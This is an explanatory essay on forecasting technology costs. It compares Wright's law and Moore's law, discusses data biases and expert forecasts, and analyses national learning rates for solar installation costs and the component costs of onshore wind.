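If b is estimated from past changes and the shocks have variance σ², the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is

σ²·[τ + (total future growth in log z)² / Σ(past yearly growth in log z)²]

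The τ term comes from new shocks, and the fraction comes from the error in b. When production grows at a constant rate, the fraction equals τ²/m, where m is the number of past changes, and the formula reduces to the random-walk formula. When past growth fluctuates, the denominator is larger and the estimate of b is more precise. If Wright's law is true, it should therefore forecast best for products whose output has been erratic.

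Lafond and colleagues followed Farmer and Lafond's hindcasting procedure, using five yearly changes for each estimate and forecasting up to twenty years ahead. For each product, they scaled both laws' errors by the same number to compare them directly. Wright's law did slightly better, mostly at the longest horizons, but they put little weight on this because few records were long enough for forecasts that far ahead.

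Wright's law showed even this slight edge only in tests that used actual future production, which no forecaster would have known. With a learning rate of 20%, a production forecast that turns out twice too high makes the cost forecast 20% too low. For someone who only wants the cost in a given year and expects business as usual, Lafond and colleagues recommend Moore's law as simpler and almost as accurate.

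As with the random walk, the forecast errors agreed with the formula once Lafond and colleagues allowed a share of each shock to arrive a year late. That share averaged 0.19 when estimated from the individual technologies, but the forecast errors were more consistent with values closer to 0.4. The Moore's law version had the same kind of mismatch.

### Why the two laws miss together

In the great majority of cases, the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size. Both forecasts start from the same latest cost and use the same past cost changes, so a run of unusually fast progress makes both too optimistic. Both also miss later shocks that neither time nor production explains, such as a materials shortage.

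For example, suppose log cost has fallen by 0.12 a year while log cumulative production has grown by 0.30 a year, so μ = 0.12 and b = 0.40. Over the next ten years, production growth slows to 0.25 a year and a shortage keeps costs high, so cost falls only to 55% of its starting level. Moore's law predicted 30%, and Wright's law, even with the correct production figures, predicted 37%. Wright's law accounts for the slower growth but not for the shortage, which causes most of the error.

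Agreement between the two forecasts is therefore no reason to trust either, because getting the same answer from both is little more informative than running one of them twice.

### How much could the contest decide?

Nagy and colleagues acknowledged that their database had too few products whose production did not grow exponentially. We can roughly calculate how serious this problem is from the estimates that Lafond and colleagues published for each technology.

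If Wright's law is true, an unusually good year for production should be followed by an unusually large fall in cost. Let s be the standard deviation of yearly growth in cumulative production and σ the typical size of the ordinary shocks to cost. With n yearly changes, the standard error of an estimate of b from these fluctuations is about σ/(s√n). For b to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for detecting an effect, the record must contain about

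n = [2σ/(b·s)]²

yearly changes. The last two columns of the table give the typical yearly shock to log cost that each law leaves unexplained.

| Technology | Changes on record | Changes needed | Unexplained by Moore's law | Unexplained by Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene | 12 | about 2,000 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Solar panels | 40 | 33 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Transistors | 37 | 19 | 0.240 | 0.226 |
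| Wind turbines | 18 | 17 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Laser diodes | 11 | 7 | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Titanium sponge | 17 | 4 | 0.099 | 0.075 |

Ethylene production grew so smoothly that using its data to distinguish the laws would take too long to be useful. Many other chemicals are similar, and chemicals make up a large part of the database. They add many forecasts to the comparison but almost no information about which law is right.

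The other five records are long enough to be informative, but they favor different laws. Wright's law leaves less unexplained for solar panels, transistors and especially titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal. Moore's law does better for laser diodes and wind turbines. The near tie therefore comes partly from uninformative data and partly from averaging over products that may really differ, so it is not good evidence that the laws are equally accurate for any one product.

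Other studies have reached firmer conclusions in both directions. Alberth (2008), cited by Lafond and colleagues, found experience curves vastly superior to a time trend. Gotway Bailey, Bui and colleagues (2012) also found that forecasts based on production beat those based on time, but their study had two authors in common with that of Nagy and colleagues and used a database of the same size, so it is hardly independent confirmation. On the other side, Funk and Magee documented large improvements in technologies that had barely entered production. Magee and others later found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially.

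Nagy and colleagues expected Moore's law to fall further behind Wright's law in accuracy over longer periods, because the improvement of information technology had accelerated. Unlike Moore's law, which has a constant annual improvement rate, Wright's law can fit this acceleration if production growth also accelerated.

Later researchers have sometimes overstated how decisive the result was. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) cites the literature as suggesting that Wright's law produces the best forecasts, then uses the law to predict that launching a kilogram into orbit will cost about $300 in 2040, compared with $3,800 today. The central forecast assumes that the mass launched keeps growing at 13.3% a year. Neither contest tested such an assumption, because both used actual production figures.

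### Technologies that left no record

A product that fails after three years has no ten-year price series. Nordhaus told Nature that "history is written only about the victors," in an article that Scientific American reprinted as *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*. He warned that the laws therefore cannot predict the path of very young technologies or which of many new energy technologies will survive.

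Suppose ten new technologies appear. Three improve at 10% a year and succeed, while seven do not improve and disappear. A database compiled later will include only the three survivors and show an average improvement of 10% a year, but the average for the original ten was 3%. An investor choosing among newcomers needs the 3% figure and the failure rate, and the database contains neither.

Publication also affects which technologies are in the data. Lafond and colleagues point out that their database consists of experience curves from earlier literature, and that researchers had reason to choose products that showed learning. They suspect that the same bias explains why early studies so often found a learning rate of about 20%. Many of the chemical records also come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so tests on them don't cover the 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of raw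 materials for many chemicals.

This selection probably affects the error estimates more than the ranking of the formulas, since all the formulas were tested on the same products. The estimates are most useful for an established product with a long record of falling costs, and least useful for a prototype.

For new technologies, expert judgment can fill some of the gaps in the data. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and others published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation needed customising, then used data on older technologies to convert the answers into learning rates. The resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100% for concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels. The results are encouraging, but all three technologies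 were already well known, and their costs may have influenced the experts' ratings.

### Formulas against experts

Asking experts to forecast costs has worked less well than using these formulas. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts made up to ten years earlier. Some forecasts came from surveys of experts and others from four statistical methods based on Wright's law or Moore's law.

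The statistical ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. This may be partly because the experts generally gave narrower ranges. But CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the statistical methods' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

Both approaches were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data did not reflect. If so, the five misses share a cause and are weaker evidence of a general bias than they appear. The researchers also warn against concluding from so few technologies that formulas usually beat experts.

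Expert forecasts failed more strikingly for batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts relevant to electric trucks, which put the battery price at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024. The article instead recommends an experience curve with a learning rate of 28% and an R² of 0.99, and predicts a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050.

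That prediction must assume that production will grow much more slowly than the 60% a year the article cites. A fall from $100 to $27 takes four doublings of cumulative production, which the industry would complete in about six years at that rate. Continuing at the same rate to 2050 would bring the price down to about 30 cents, far less than the materials in a battery cost. A formula can correct experts' caution about costs, but forecasters still have to judge how long the growth in production will last.

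Experts may also be cautious for social reasons. The researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for forecasting an 80% fall in ten years. That is a decline of only 15% a year, not much faster than the long-run rate for solar panels.

Energy-economy models used to be wrong in the same way as the experts. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that these models substantially overestimated the future cost of renewables, while forecasts from past cost trends did quite well. They also report that the two kinds of forecast now agree much more closely, but *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites recent studies in which many of the projections modellers use were still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

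### The choice of law is still open

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work and ends with an agenda for further research. Baumgärtner and Farmer also leave open which formula forecasts best. They relied on the earlier results for dozens of technologies and did not repeat the comparison for solar and wind, because a test on two short global series would have been meaningless.

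*The structure of technological learning* (2026) places the main uncertainty in how widely experience is shared, rather than in the choice of formula. It examines electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. A forecaster can assume that every unit made anywhere lowers the cost of all the others, or that experience stays within one region, one design or one part of the plant. The study found that these assumptions can lead to materially different forecasts even when the learning rate is the same. Neither contest tested them, because each technology had a single cost and a single count of production.

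## Solar installation costs by country: one learning rate or many?

Solar panels sell for nearly the same price worldwide, but the cost of the rest of a solar plant varies by country. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, a kilowatt of panels cost about $260 in 2023, while the rest of the plant's investment cost, called the balance-of-system cost, ranged from about $300 to $900 depending on the country. Balance-of-system cost covers inverters, mounts and cables, which manufacturers can ship anywhere, but also labour, permits and taxes, which are local.

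A forecaster can apply one pooled learning rate to every country or estimate a separate rate for each country from its own short, noisy record.

### Estimates for more than 20 countries

Elshurafa, Albardi and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Learning Curve of Solar PV Balance-of-Systems for Over 20 Countries*, fitted Wright's law to the cost of residential systems in countries with over 85% of the world's solar capacity. Balance-of-system costs are rarely published, so they subtracted the world price of panels from the total cost of a system in each country. Their global learning rate was about 11%, against 20% for panels. (They call the 11% a progress ratio, a term that usually refers to the remaining 89%.)

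The estimates use nominal dollars, which makes learning look slower than it was. If prices in general rise by 2% a year and cumulative installations grow at a rate of 0.30 a year, inflation lowers the fitted exponent by 0.02/0.30 = 0.067. A learning rate of 15% would then appear as 11%.

The national rates varied widely. The table shows the fall in cost per doubling of cumulative installations for seven countries. The first two estimates come from a separate regression for each country. The last comes from a joint regression for all countries that also lets the exponent vary with the prices of oil, polysilicon, steel and consumer goods.

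| Country | Years of data | Separate, residential installations | Separate, all installations | Joint, all installations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2004–2015 | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Japan | 1992–2015 | 16% | 14% | 13% |
| Norway | 1997–2014 | 70% | 73% | 7% |
| Spain | 2008–2013 | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Sweden | 2000–2014 | 27% | 30% | 25% |
| United Kingdom | 2000–2008 | −6% | 18% | 15% |
| United States | 2004–2014 | 10% | 16% | 7% |

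Spain's estimated learning rate of 99% would mean that installation costs fall by 99% with each doubling of cumulative installations. The estimate comes from six years in which cumulative installations can hardly have grown. With the fitted exponent of 6.9, even a tenfold fall in costs would imply that installations grew by only about 40%. In Britain, costs appear to rise with experience if it is measured by residential systems alone, but to fall quickly if solar farms are included.

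Much of the spread disappears in the joint regression, where 18 of the 26 countries have learning rates between 5% and 9%. This is partly because joint estimation can base the value for a country with little data on the other countries. When Elshurafa and colleagues ran a joint regression on residential installations without the four price series, a third of the countries, nine in all, including Spain and Norway, received the same exponent of 0.274, which is in effect a pooled rate.

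Subtracting a world panel price introduces another error. If a country pays $100 a kilowatt more than the world price for its panels, the extra $100 is counted in its balance-of-system cost. Elshurafa and colleagues attribute Belgium's fast learning to the drop in panel prices in 2008, but an accurate subtraction would have removed that drop.

Baumgärtner and Farmer use the same subtraction but correct for inflation, use more recent data and include more than residential systems. They find that balance-of-system costs have fallen about as fast as panel prices, by around 12% a year. When they relate these costs to each country's own cumulative installations, the pooled exponent is 0.31, which corresponds to a learning rate of 19%. The gap between 19% and 11% may reflect inflation, or installation costs may have fallen faster for large solar farms than for rooftop systems.

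### Four models tested on 42 countries

Baumgärtner and Farmer compared four ways to forecast balance-of-system costs, using records from 42 countries.

| Model | What lowers a country's cost | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Global Wright | Cumulative installations worldwide | One exponent, from the global average |
| Local Wright, pooled | Cumulative installations in that country | One exponent for all countries |
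| Local Moore, pooled | Time | One annual rate for all countries |
| Local Wright, group-specific | Cumulative installations in that country | A separate exponent for each country |

They fitted each model to every five-year window in the data, such as 2000–2004, and forecast costs for the later years on record. They then compared the typical size of the errors in log cost at each forecast horizon.

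Group-specific rates gave the worst forecasts, and the other three models were about equally accurate, as we would expect. Most countries' cumulative installations grew roughly exponentially, so by Sahal's equivalence local Wright and local Moore make similar forecasts. National and global installations also grew together, so using one instead of the other makes little difference to the forecast.

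The short window puts group-specific rates at a disadvantage, because five yearly costs contain only four yearly changes. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect that disadvantage to disappear or even reverse with longer records. Estimating the rates from the full record leaves no later data to forecast, so they used theory instead of a hindcast to examine this.

### When a separate rate pays

Suppose each country's log cost falls at its own true rate μ each year, apart from random shocks with variance σ², and that these true rates vary between countries with variance V. As with the random walk, a rate estimated from one country's m yearly changes has error variance σ²/m.

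Alternatively, the forecaster can use the average rate of many countries. If there are enough of them to estimate that average accurately, the remaining error is the difference between this country and the average, which has variance

V

A forecast multiplies either error by the horizon, and future shocks affect both forecasts equally. The separate rate is therefore better on average only if σ²/m is less than V, or

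m > σ²/V

For example, suppose the yearly shock is 0.15 and true rates have a standard deviation of 0.03, so σ²/V = 25. After four yearly changes, the separate rate is typically wrong by 0.075 a year, which makes a ten-year forecast wrong by a factor of 2.1. The pooled rate is typically wrong by 0.03 a year, or a factor of 1.35 over ten years. The two are equally accurate after 25 changes. After 100, the separate rate's ten-year error falls to a factor of 1.16, while the pooled rate's is still 1.35.

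Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate a yearly shock of 0.42 for national balance-of-system costs. They describe the national exponents with a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve that allows only positive values, with a variance of 0.0118. The threshold below which the pooled rate has the advantage is then 0.42²/0.0118, or about 15 observations. (They reverse this relationship in one sentence of their supplement but state it correctly in their conclusions.) About half of the countries have fewer than 15 observations. In every country with more, the 90% confidence interval for its own exponent included the pooled exponent, so they saw no reason to use separate rates anywhere.

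The threshold is probably much higher than 15 years. The formula counts years, which is correct for an annual rate. For a Wright's law exponent, however, the error variance is σ²/Σ(Δlog z)², so the sum of squared log growth has to exceed 15. A year adds 1 to that sum only if cumulative installations grow 2.7-fold. Over the last two decades, solar capacity in the fastest-growing countries rose about 10,000-fold. Spread evenly, that growth adds only 0.21 a year, so such a country would need about 70 years of data, or fewer if its growth were uneven.

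The variance of 0.0118 is probably also too high, because the exponents are estimates and their spread includes estimation error. Baumgärtner and Farmer left out three exponents above 1.5, which lowers the variance, but exponents that large are more likely to come from bad data than from unusually fast learning.

### Partial pooling

A forecaster does not have to choose between the two rates. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2025), in *Forecasting with panel data*, analyse forecasts for large collections of similar series and find the same trade-off. The error from estimating each series separately shrinks as the records lengthen, while the error from ignoring real differences between series remains however much data there is. They recommend a weighted average of the two forecasts. In the simplest case, with one rate per country, the best weight on the country's own rate is

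weight = V/(V + σ²/m) = m/(m + σ²/V)

With σ²/V = 15, a country's own rate gets a weight of 25% after 5 yearly changes, 50% after 15 and 75% after 45. After 15 changes, the separate and pooled rates are equally accurate, and their average has half the error variance of either.

For Wright's law, the sum of squared growth again replaces m, so Spain's own exponent of 6.9 has little effect on its combined estimate. If Spanish installations grew by 40% in total over five yearly changes, that exponent would get a weight of about 0.15%, and combining it with the shared exponent of 0.274 would give 0.284.

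In practice V is unknown. Empirical Bayes estimates it from the spread of the separate estimates, then pulls each of them towards the average. Pesaran and colleagues tested this method on house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas and on 187 categories of consumer prices. Of all the methods they compared, separate estimates gave the least accurate forecasts for more than half of the areas and 44% of the price categories. Full pooling gave the least accurate forecasts for another 40% of the categories. Empirical Bayes was more accurate than separate estimates for over 90% of the areas and 98% of the categories, and it was never the least accurate method for any category.

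Baumgärtner and Farmer did not include partial pooling in their comparison, so its value for solar costs is untested. Pesaran and colleagues warn that pooled and Bayesian forecasts are optimal only if the series are independent or weakly related, but solar costs in different countries are strongly related.

### How 42 countries shrink to about five

When costs fall in one country, they tend to fall in others in the same year, so each additional country adds less information than its record seems to contain. To measure this, Baumgärtner and Farmer calculated an effective number of independent series, a method from meteorology:

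N* = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λs are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the countries' yearly changes. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one pattern of joint movement, uncorrelated with the others. If the changes in all 42 countries were independent and had equal variance, the eigenvalues would be equal and N* would be 42. If the changes were perfectly correlated, only one eigenvalue would be nonzero and N* would be 1.

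The result for solar was about 5. (One passage of the paper gives nine, as does Baumgärtner's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (2025), which contains an earlier version of the test.) It does not take very strong correlations to produce such a low number. If every pair of countries has the same correlation r and the same variance, the formula becomes

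N* = N / [1 + (N − 1)r²]

and 42 countries are worth only 5 when r is 0.42.

This weakens the evidence against group-specific rates. Conventional tests found the larger errors from these rates significant at the 99% level, but those tests treat the countries as independent. If the 42 series contain only as much information as 5 independent ones, the tests understate the standard errors by a factor of roughly √(42/5), or 2.9. A result that just reaches the 99% level would then be less than one standard error from zero. Baumgärtner and Farmer acknowledge the problem and state in their Methods section that the hindcasts show no statistically significant differences between models.

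Subtracting the global average from each country's log cost removes the movements all countries share and raises the effective number to about 15. It stays well below 42 because costs in neighbouring countries may still move together and because the data have many gaps. Only 22 of the countries have more than ten years of data.

### National costs drift back to the average

After the subtraction, each country is left with a deviation x, the difference between its log cost and the global average. Baumgärtner and Farmer model the deviation as

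x(t+1) = ρ·x(t) + shock

with ρ of about 0.85 for solar, so 15% of any gap closes each year on average. They give the time scale as 1/(1 − ρ), or about 6.6 years, after which roughly a third of the gap remains. A country whose balance-of-system cost is 50% above average should be about 8% above it ten years later, apart from new shocks.

Their preferred forecast combines this equation with the global Wright model. They compared it with the pooled local Wright model using a score that depends on a forecast's width as well as its centre. For each forecast, they simulated 500 possible costs. The score is the average distance between the simulated costs and the actual cost, minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated costs. Lower scores are better. If a bell-shaped forecast is centred on the actual cost, doubling its width doubles its score.

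The global model's central forecasts were no more accurate than the local model's, but it scored better at every horizon except one year because the local model's intervals were too wide. In the local model, each country's costs follow an independent random walk, so costs in different countries drift apart. With yearly shocks of 0.42, the variance of log costs between countries would grow by about 1.8 in a decade. A chart in Baumgärtner's thesis shows that the actual variance stayed below 0.5 from the mid-1990s to 2020 and declined over time.

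Part of that decline in variance may come from the way the costs were calculated. National differences in panel prices end up in the balance-of-system figures, and these differences shrank as Chinese manufacturers came to dominate the market. But even a constant variance would be evidence against independent random walks.

Baumgärtner and Farmer think deviations fade because countries learn from each other within a few years. This is plausible because an installer can copy a better mounting system or buy a cheaper inverter from abroad. But errors in the data would also make deviations appear to fade, since a figure that is too high by mistake is likely to be followed by a normal one. Estimates of ρ also tend to be too low when records are short, so real deviations may last longer than the 6.6-year estimate implies.

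A regression that includes both national and global experience suggests that both help lower balance-of-system costs. The exponent is 0.17 for a country's own cumulative installations and 0.18 for the world's. A country's balance-of-system cost would therefore fall by 11% if its own total doubled and by 12% if the world total doubled, with the other total roughly constant in each case. The regression has no time trend, however, so either exponent may include progress that would have happened anyway, as in the wartime factories.

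### Lasting gaps between countries

Other researchers, Barbrook-Johnson and Tankwa (2023), concluded in *Increasing inequality between countries in key renewable energy costs* that differences between countries in the cost of solar and wind power were increasing even as average costs fell. Tankwa and Barbrook-Johnson (2025), in *Who rides the renewable cost curve?*, used 34 years of data from 72 countries and again found widening gaps. Countries also tended to keep their places in the cost rankings, with a correlation above 0.75 from one year to the next. The researchers warn that lower-income countries may pay a lasting premium for clean energy.

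The rankings can be stable even if countries are drifting back to the average, because a ρ of 0.85 implies a strong correlation from one year to the next but a correlation of only 0.20 over ten years. To tell temporary gaps from permanent ones, a forecaster needs the correlation over longer periods. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the correlation decays roughly as their model predicts.

The widening gaps are harder to reconcile with the narrowing that Baumgärtner and Farmer report. One likely reason is that Tankwa and Barbrook-Johnson adjusted costs for purchasing power. If goods in general cost 40% as much in one country as in the United States, a kilowatt of panels bought there at the world price of $260 counts as $650, because $260 buys as much there as $650 does in the United States. This adjustment sensibly measures what solar power costs a poor country relative to its other needs,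 but it can show a large gap between countries that pay the same dollar price. That gap can widen because exchange rates change or more poor countries enter the data.

The two groups are closer on the sources of improvement. Tankwa and Barbrook-Johnson attribute 60% to 75% of the fall in countries' solar costs to global learning. Suppose panels accounted for half of the fall and balance-of-system costs for the other half. If all of the improvement in panels and half of the improvement in balance-of-system costs were global, global learning would account for 75% of the fall.

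Much of the disagreement is about cost levels, and a gap in cost levels does not imply a difference in learning rates. Elshurafa and colleagues give the example of one country where balance-of-system cost falls from $4 to $3 a watt and another where it stays at $2. Only the first country is learning, but the second is still cheaper. A forecaster can therefore apply a pooled rate of improvement to each country's current cost.

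The next table shows what each assumption implies for two countries where costs are now $300 and $900 a kilowatt, if the average cost falls by 12% a year.

| Assumption | Cheaper country in ten years | Dearer country in ten years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate, and the gap in level lasts | $84 | $251 | 3.0 |
| Same rate, and the gap fades with ρ = 0.85 | $130 | $161 | 1.2 |
| Costs fall by 12% a year in one country and 8% in the other | $84 | $391 | 4.7 |

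If costs fall by the same percentage in both countries, installation still costs three times as much in the more expensive one, but the difference shrinks from $600 to $167. A study that measures the gap in dollars would therefore find convergence, even though the ratio has not changed.

Differences between countries in the cost of solar electricity will last longer than differences in the cost of building solar plants. Baumgärtner and Farmer attribute about half of the variance in countries' log cost of electricity to how much power a panel produces in each country, which depends mainly on sunshine. The cost of building plants and the cost of finance account for about a quarter each. If every country paid the same to build a plant, the standard deviation of log electricity costs would fall by only 13%. National solar electricity costs can fall at the same rate for decades while the ratios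 between them stay the same, so their high correlation is not enough to support the prediction in Baumgärtner's thesis that they will probably converge.

### What national supply chains would have cost

Even for panels, a single world price is only an approximation. Helveston, He and Davidson (2022), in *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains*, put the 2020 price per kilowatt at $250 in China, $357 in Germany and $424 in the United States. They fitted a version of Wright's law that also includes the price of silicon and found learning rates of 33% for China, 26% for the United States and 20% for Germany. All three countries drew on the same global experience, so the different rates reflect how local prices changed relative to one another, perhaps partly because of tariffs and subsidies.

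They then asked what would have happened if, from about 2006, each country had gradually stopped benefiting from installations abroad. By 2020, panels would have cost 54% more in China, 83% more in Germany and 107% more in the United States. Over the whole period, the three countries would have spent an extra $67 billion.

The calculation assumes that experience caused all of the price decline the model attributes to it. In the American case, the higher price corresponds to about a fifth as much experience. If only half of the fitted exponent came from production and the rest from outside progress, a split like the one in the wartime data, the same loss of experience would have raised the price by 44% instead of 107%. On the other hand, Helveston and colleagues did not include the cost of moving whole supply chains, which would have made national production even more expensive.

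They limited the study to panels because they believed that learning about permitting, installation and marketing mostly stays within a country. The fading national deviations suggest that this knowledge spreads between countries more than they assumed, though the similar exponents for local and global experience are compatible with both views.

### How much did China contribute?

Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that China accounts for only about 0.05% of the total decline in the cost of solar power, although it made 78% of the world's solar cells and panels in 2021 and many people credit it with making solar power cheap. Solar became roughly 10,000 times cheaper between 1957 and today, but it was already 1,000 times cheaper by 2005, and Chinese panels entered the world market only around 2007. Since 2006 the cost has fallen by a further factor of 10. Chinese panels are about six times cheaper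 than those in protected markets such as Japan, so Baumgärtner and Farmer credit China with about half of that factor of 10, or a factor of 5. Dividing 5 by 10,000 gives 0.05%.

That is a share of the decline in dollars, which gives nearly all the weight to the earliest years. If a panel cost $10,000 at the start and costs $1 now, the first halving saved $5,000, while the fall from $10 to $1 saved $9. A further fall from $1 to zero would add only 0.01% to the total decline.

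For exponential improvement, the natural measure is the share of the decline in log cost, in which every halving counts equally. A factor of 5 out of 10,000 is then

ln 5 / ln 10,000 = 1.61/9.21 = 17%

On the same assumption, China accounts for ln 5/ln 10, or 70%, of the decline since 2006. If "half of the factor of 10" instead means half of the decline in log cost, China accounts for a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and for 12.5% of the decline since 1957.

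The factor of 5 is a rough guess because it relies on prices in Japan, a single protected market. If China had never entered the industry, other countries might have built large factories, and panels might have cost less than Japanese prices suggest. If the guess is right, panels would cost about $1,300 a kilowatt without China instead of $260, which would roughly double the average cost of building a solar plant.

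## Onshore wind: a total cost whose parts fall at different rates

Onshore wind turbines have become much cheaper since 1980, but the cost of everything else in a wind farm has hardly changed. A single rate fitted to the total cost can match the past well and still give a forecast that is far too low, because the part that stays flat makes up a larger share of the total every year. One rate does describe the cost of a whole solar plant, because the panels and the rest of the plant have become cheaper at about the same rate.

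### Why the total slows down

Suppose a wind farm costs 100. Its turbines cost 60 and become cheaper at μ = 0.04, and everything else costs 40 and stays flat. After t years the total is

C(t) = 60·exp(−0.04t) + 40

The total falls by 2.4% a year at first. After thirty years the turbines cost 18 and the total is 58, so the same 4% decline in turbine costs lowers the total by only 1.2% a year. Extrapolating the initial rate for sixty years gives a total of 24, but the actual total is 45, and it can never fall below the 40 that the other parts cost.

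In general, the improvement rate of a total is the average of its components' rates, weighted by their current shares s of the cost:

μ(total) = Σ s·μ(component)

The slow components' shares keep growing, so this average keeps falling. Each year it drops by the weighted variance of the component rates, which is zero only if all the components improve equally fast. In the example the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.04², or about 0.0004, so the average falls from 2.4% to 2.0% in the first ten years. If every component keeps improving, the total cost has no floor, but it eventually falls only as fast as its slowest component. The same happens under Wright's law, with the logarithm of cumulative production in place of time.

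Moore's 1975 analysis of chips did not have this problem, because his three sources of growth multiplied each other and a product of exponentials is also an exponential. A sum of exponentials is an exponential only if their rates are equal.

The bend is hard to see in data. Over the first twenty years of the example, the total stays within about 2% of an exponential drawn through its first and last values. Yearly shocks to wind turbine costs are about 5%, which is enough to hide the bend.

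### Turbines against the rest of the wind farm

Baumgärtner and Farmer found that turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the balance-of-system cost of wind farms has shown no trend. If both patterns continue, the average cost of wind electricity, in 2020 dollars, will fall to about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off near $35. Wind electricity would then cost about five times their median forecast for solar in 2050. The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law hardly affects the wind forecast, because most of the cost in 2050 is balance-of-system cost, which follows neither law.

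If the part of the cost above the floor shrinks by 4% a year, the $8 remaining in 2050 corresponds to about $24 in 2023, so the total in 2023 would be about $59. That total would fall by only about 1.6% a year at first.

As with solar, Baumgärtner and Farmer calculated balance-of-system costs by subtraction, this time subtracting turbine prices from total investment costs. They then regressed these costs on cumulative installations, allowing each country its own cost level. The exponent was 0.022 for a country's own installations and 0.026 for the world's, compared with 0.31 and 0.37 for solar. The exponent of 0.022, which means that costs fall by 1.5% each time a country's installations double, was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

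The subtraction requires choosing a date for the turbine price, because developers order turbines a year or two before a wind farm opens. Baumgärtner and Farmer used turbine prices from 1.5 years earlier, then repeated the regressions with delays from zero to three years. No exponent exceeded 0.031, and none was significant at the 5% level. They also held out the most recent data, forecast it from the rest, and found no statistically significant difference between forecast and outcome.

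These tests make rapid learning unlikely but cannot rule out slower learning, because national balance-of-system costs range from $200 to $1,500 a kilowatt and the 59 national records contain only about as much information as 17 independent ones. If the exponent is 0.022 and installations grow by 20% a year, balance-of-system costs will be about 10% lower by 2050. That would barely change the forecast for 2050, but the cost floor would keep falling slowly.

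The subtraction may also hide a rise in balance-of-system costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer subtracted a smoothed Western turbine price, according to their chart of turbine prices. Chinese turbines have been cheaper since about 2005, so subtracting the Western price removes too much from the total cost in countries that buy them. Balance-of-system costs there would then appear to fall even if they were constant.

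Baumgärtner and Farmer's explanation is turbine size. Larger turbines on taller towers have made wind power cheaper, but they are also harder to install, which may have cancelled out what installers learned. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, so installers could keep improving at the same job. Gerarden, Reguant and Xu (2025), in *The Role of Industrial Policy in the Renewable Energy Sector*, also attribute most technological progress in wind to bigger turbines, which they describe as difficult to transport. The explanation is plausible, but Baumgärtner and Farmer did not test it, for example by comparing installation costs for large and small turbines in the same country and year.

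### Is $35 a floor?

The average cost of electricity from new onshore wind farms already appears to be below the floor. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) put it at $33 per megawatt-hour in 2025, or roughly $27 in the 2020 dollars that Baumgärtner and Farmer use.

Much of the difference comes from how the two groups measure and average costs. Dardour and colleagues weight wind farms by capacity, and China built three-quarters of the capacity added in 2025. Without China, their average is $51. They also assume that new wind farms will produce 36% of their maximum output, a figure that, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer, relies mostly on developers' expectations. Baumgärtner and Farmer use actual generation, and their average across countries for 2022 works out to 24%. A wind farm that produces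 24% instead of 36% costs 1.5 times as much per megawatt-hour, which alone would raise $27 to $40. The $35 is therefore a forecast for an average mix of countries, sites and interest rates, and individual wind farms can be much cheaper.

A more serious disagreement is about whether wind farms are becoming more productive. Dardour and colleagues report that the output of new wind farms rose from 27% of the maximum in 2010 to 36% in 2025, which they attribute to larger rotors and taller towers. That increase would lower the cost of electricity by 25% even if a kilowatt of capacity cost the same to build. If the increase continued, the cost would not stop falling at $35.

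Baumgärtner and Farmer found no significant upward trend in actual national generation per kilowatt of capacity, after allowing for a loss of 1.6% a year as turbines age. They attribute the rise in their global average to new countries entering the data. Actual generation is the better guide to what buyers get, but it falls when grid operators order wind farms to stop producing, so it may understate how much the turbines have improved.

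### Chinese and Western turbines

Even the turbine cost combines two different trends. Chinese and Western turbines cost about the same in the early 2000s, but according to Baumgärtner and Farmer, Chinese ones now cost about a third as much.

Dardour and colleagues give recent prices of $199 a kilowatt in China in late 2025 and about $1,104 elsewhere in early 2026. These prices seem to show an even larger gap, but Chinese contracts often exclude the tower, delivery and installation. Chinese manufacturers charge roughly double their domestic price for exports, or about $400 a kilowatt, which is again around a third of the price elsewhere.

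Some of the gap may reflect low profits rather than low costs. Chinese prices fell after 2021 as the industry had too many factories and lost its subsidies. In October 2024 twelve manufacturers signed an agreement to discourage unfair pricing, and prices rose 3% over the following year.

A forecaster could fit one law to all turbines or a separate law to each group. Baumgärtner and Farmer used a single law based on worldwide installations, but said they could not tell which approach forecasts better. When they tested the single law on past data, its forecasts tended to be too high, but chance could explain the bias. A model that counted each group's experience separately passed the same test, so the test did not show which approach forecasts better.

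The prices have differed for only about twenty years, and each test uses fifteen of them, five for fitting and ten for the forecast. Overlapping forecasts add little independent evidence, so there is roughly one independent ten-year test for each group. If the two approaches were equally good, separate laws would forecast better in both tests a quarter of the time. As with national solar costs, a separate rate also has to differ enough to make up for the larger error in estimating it.

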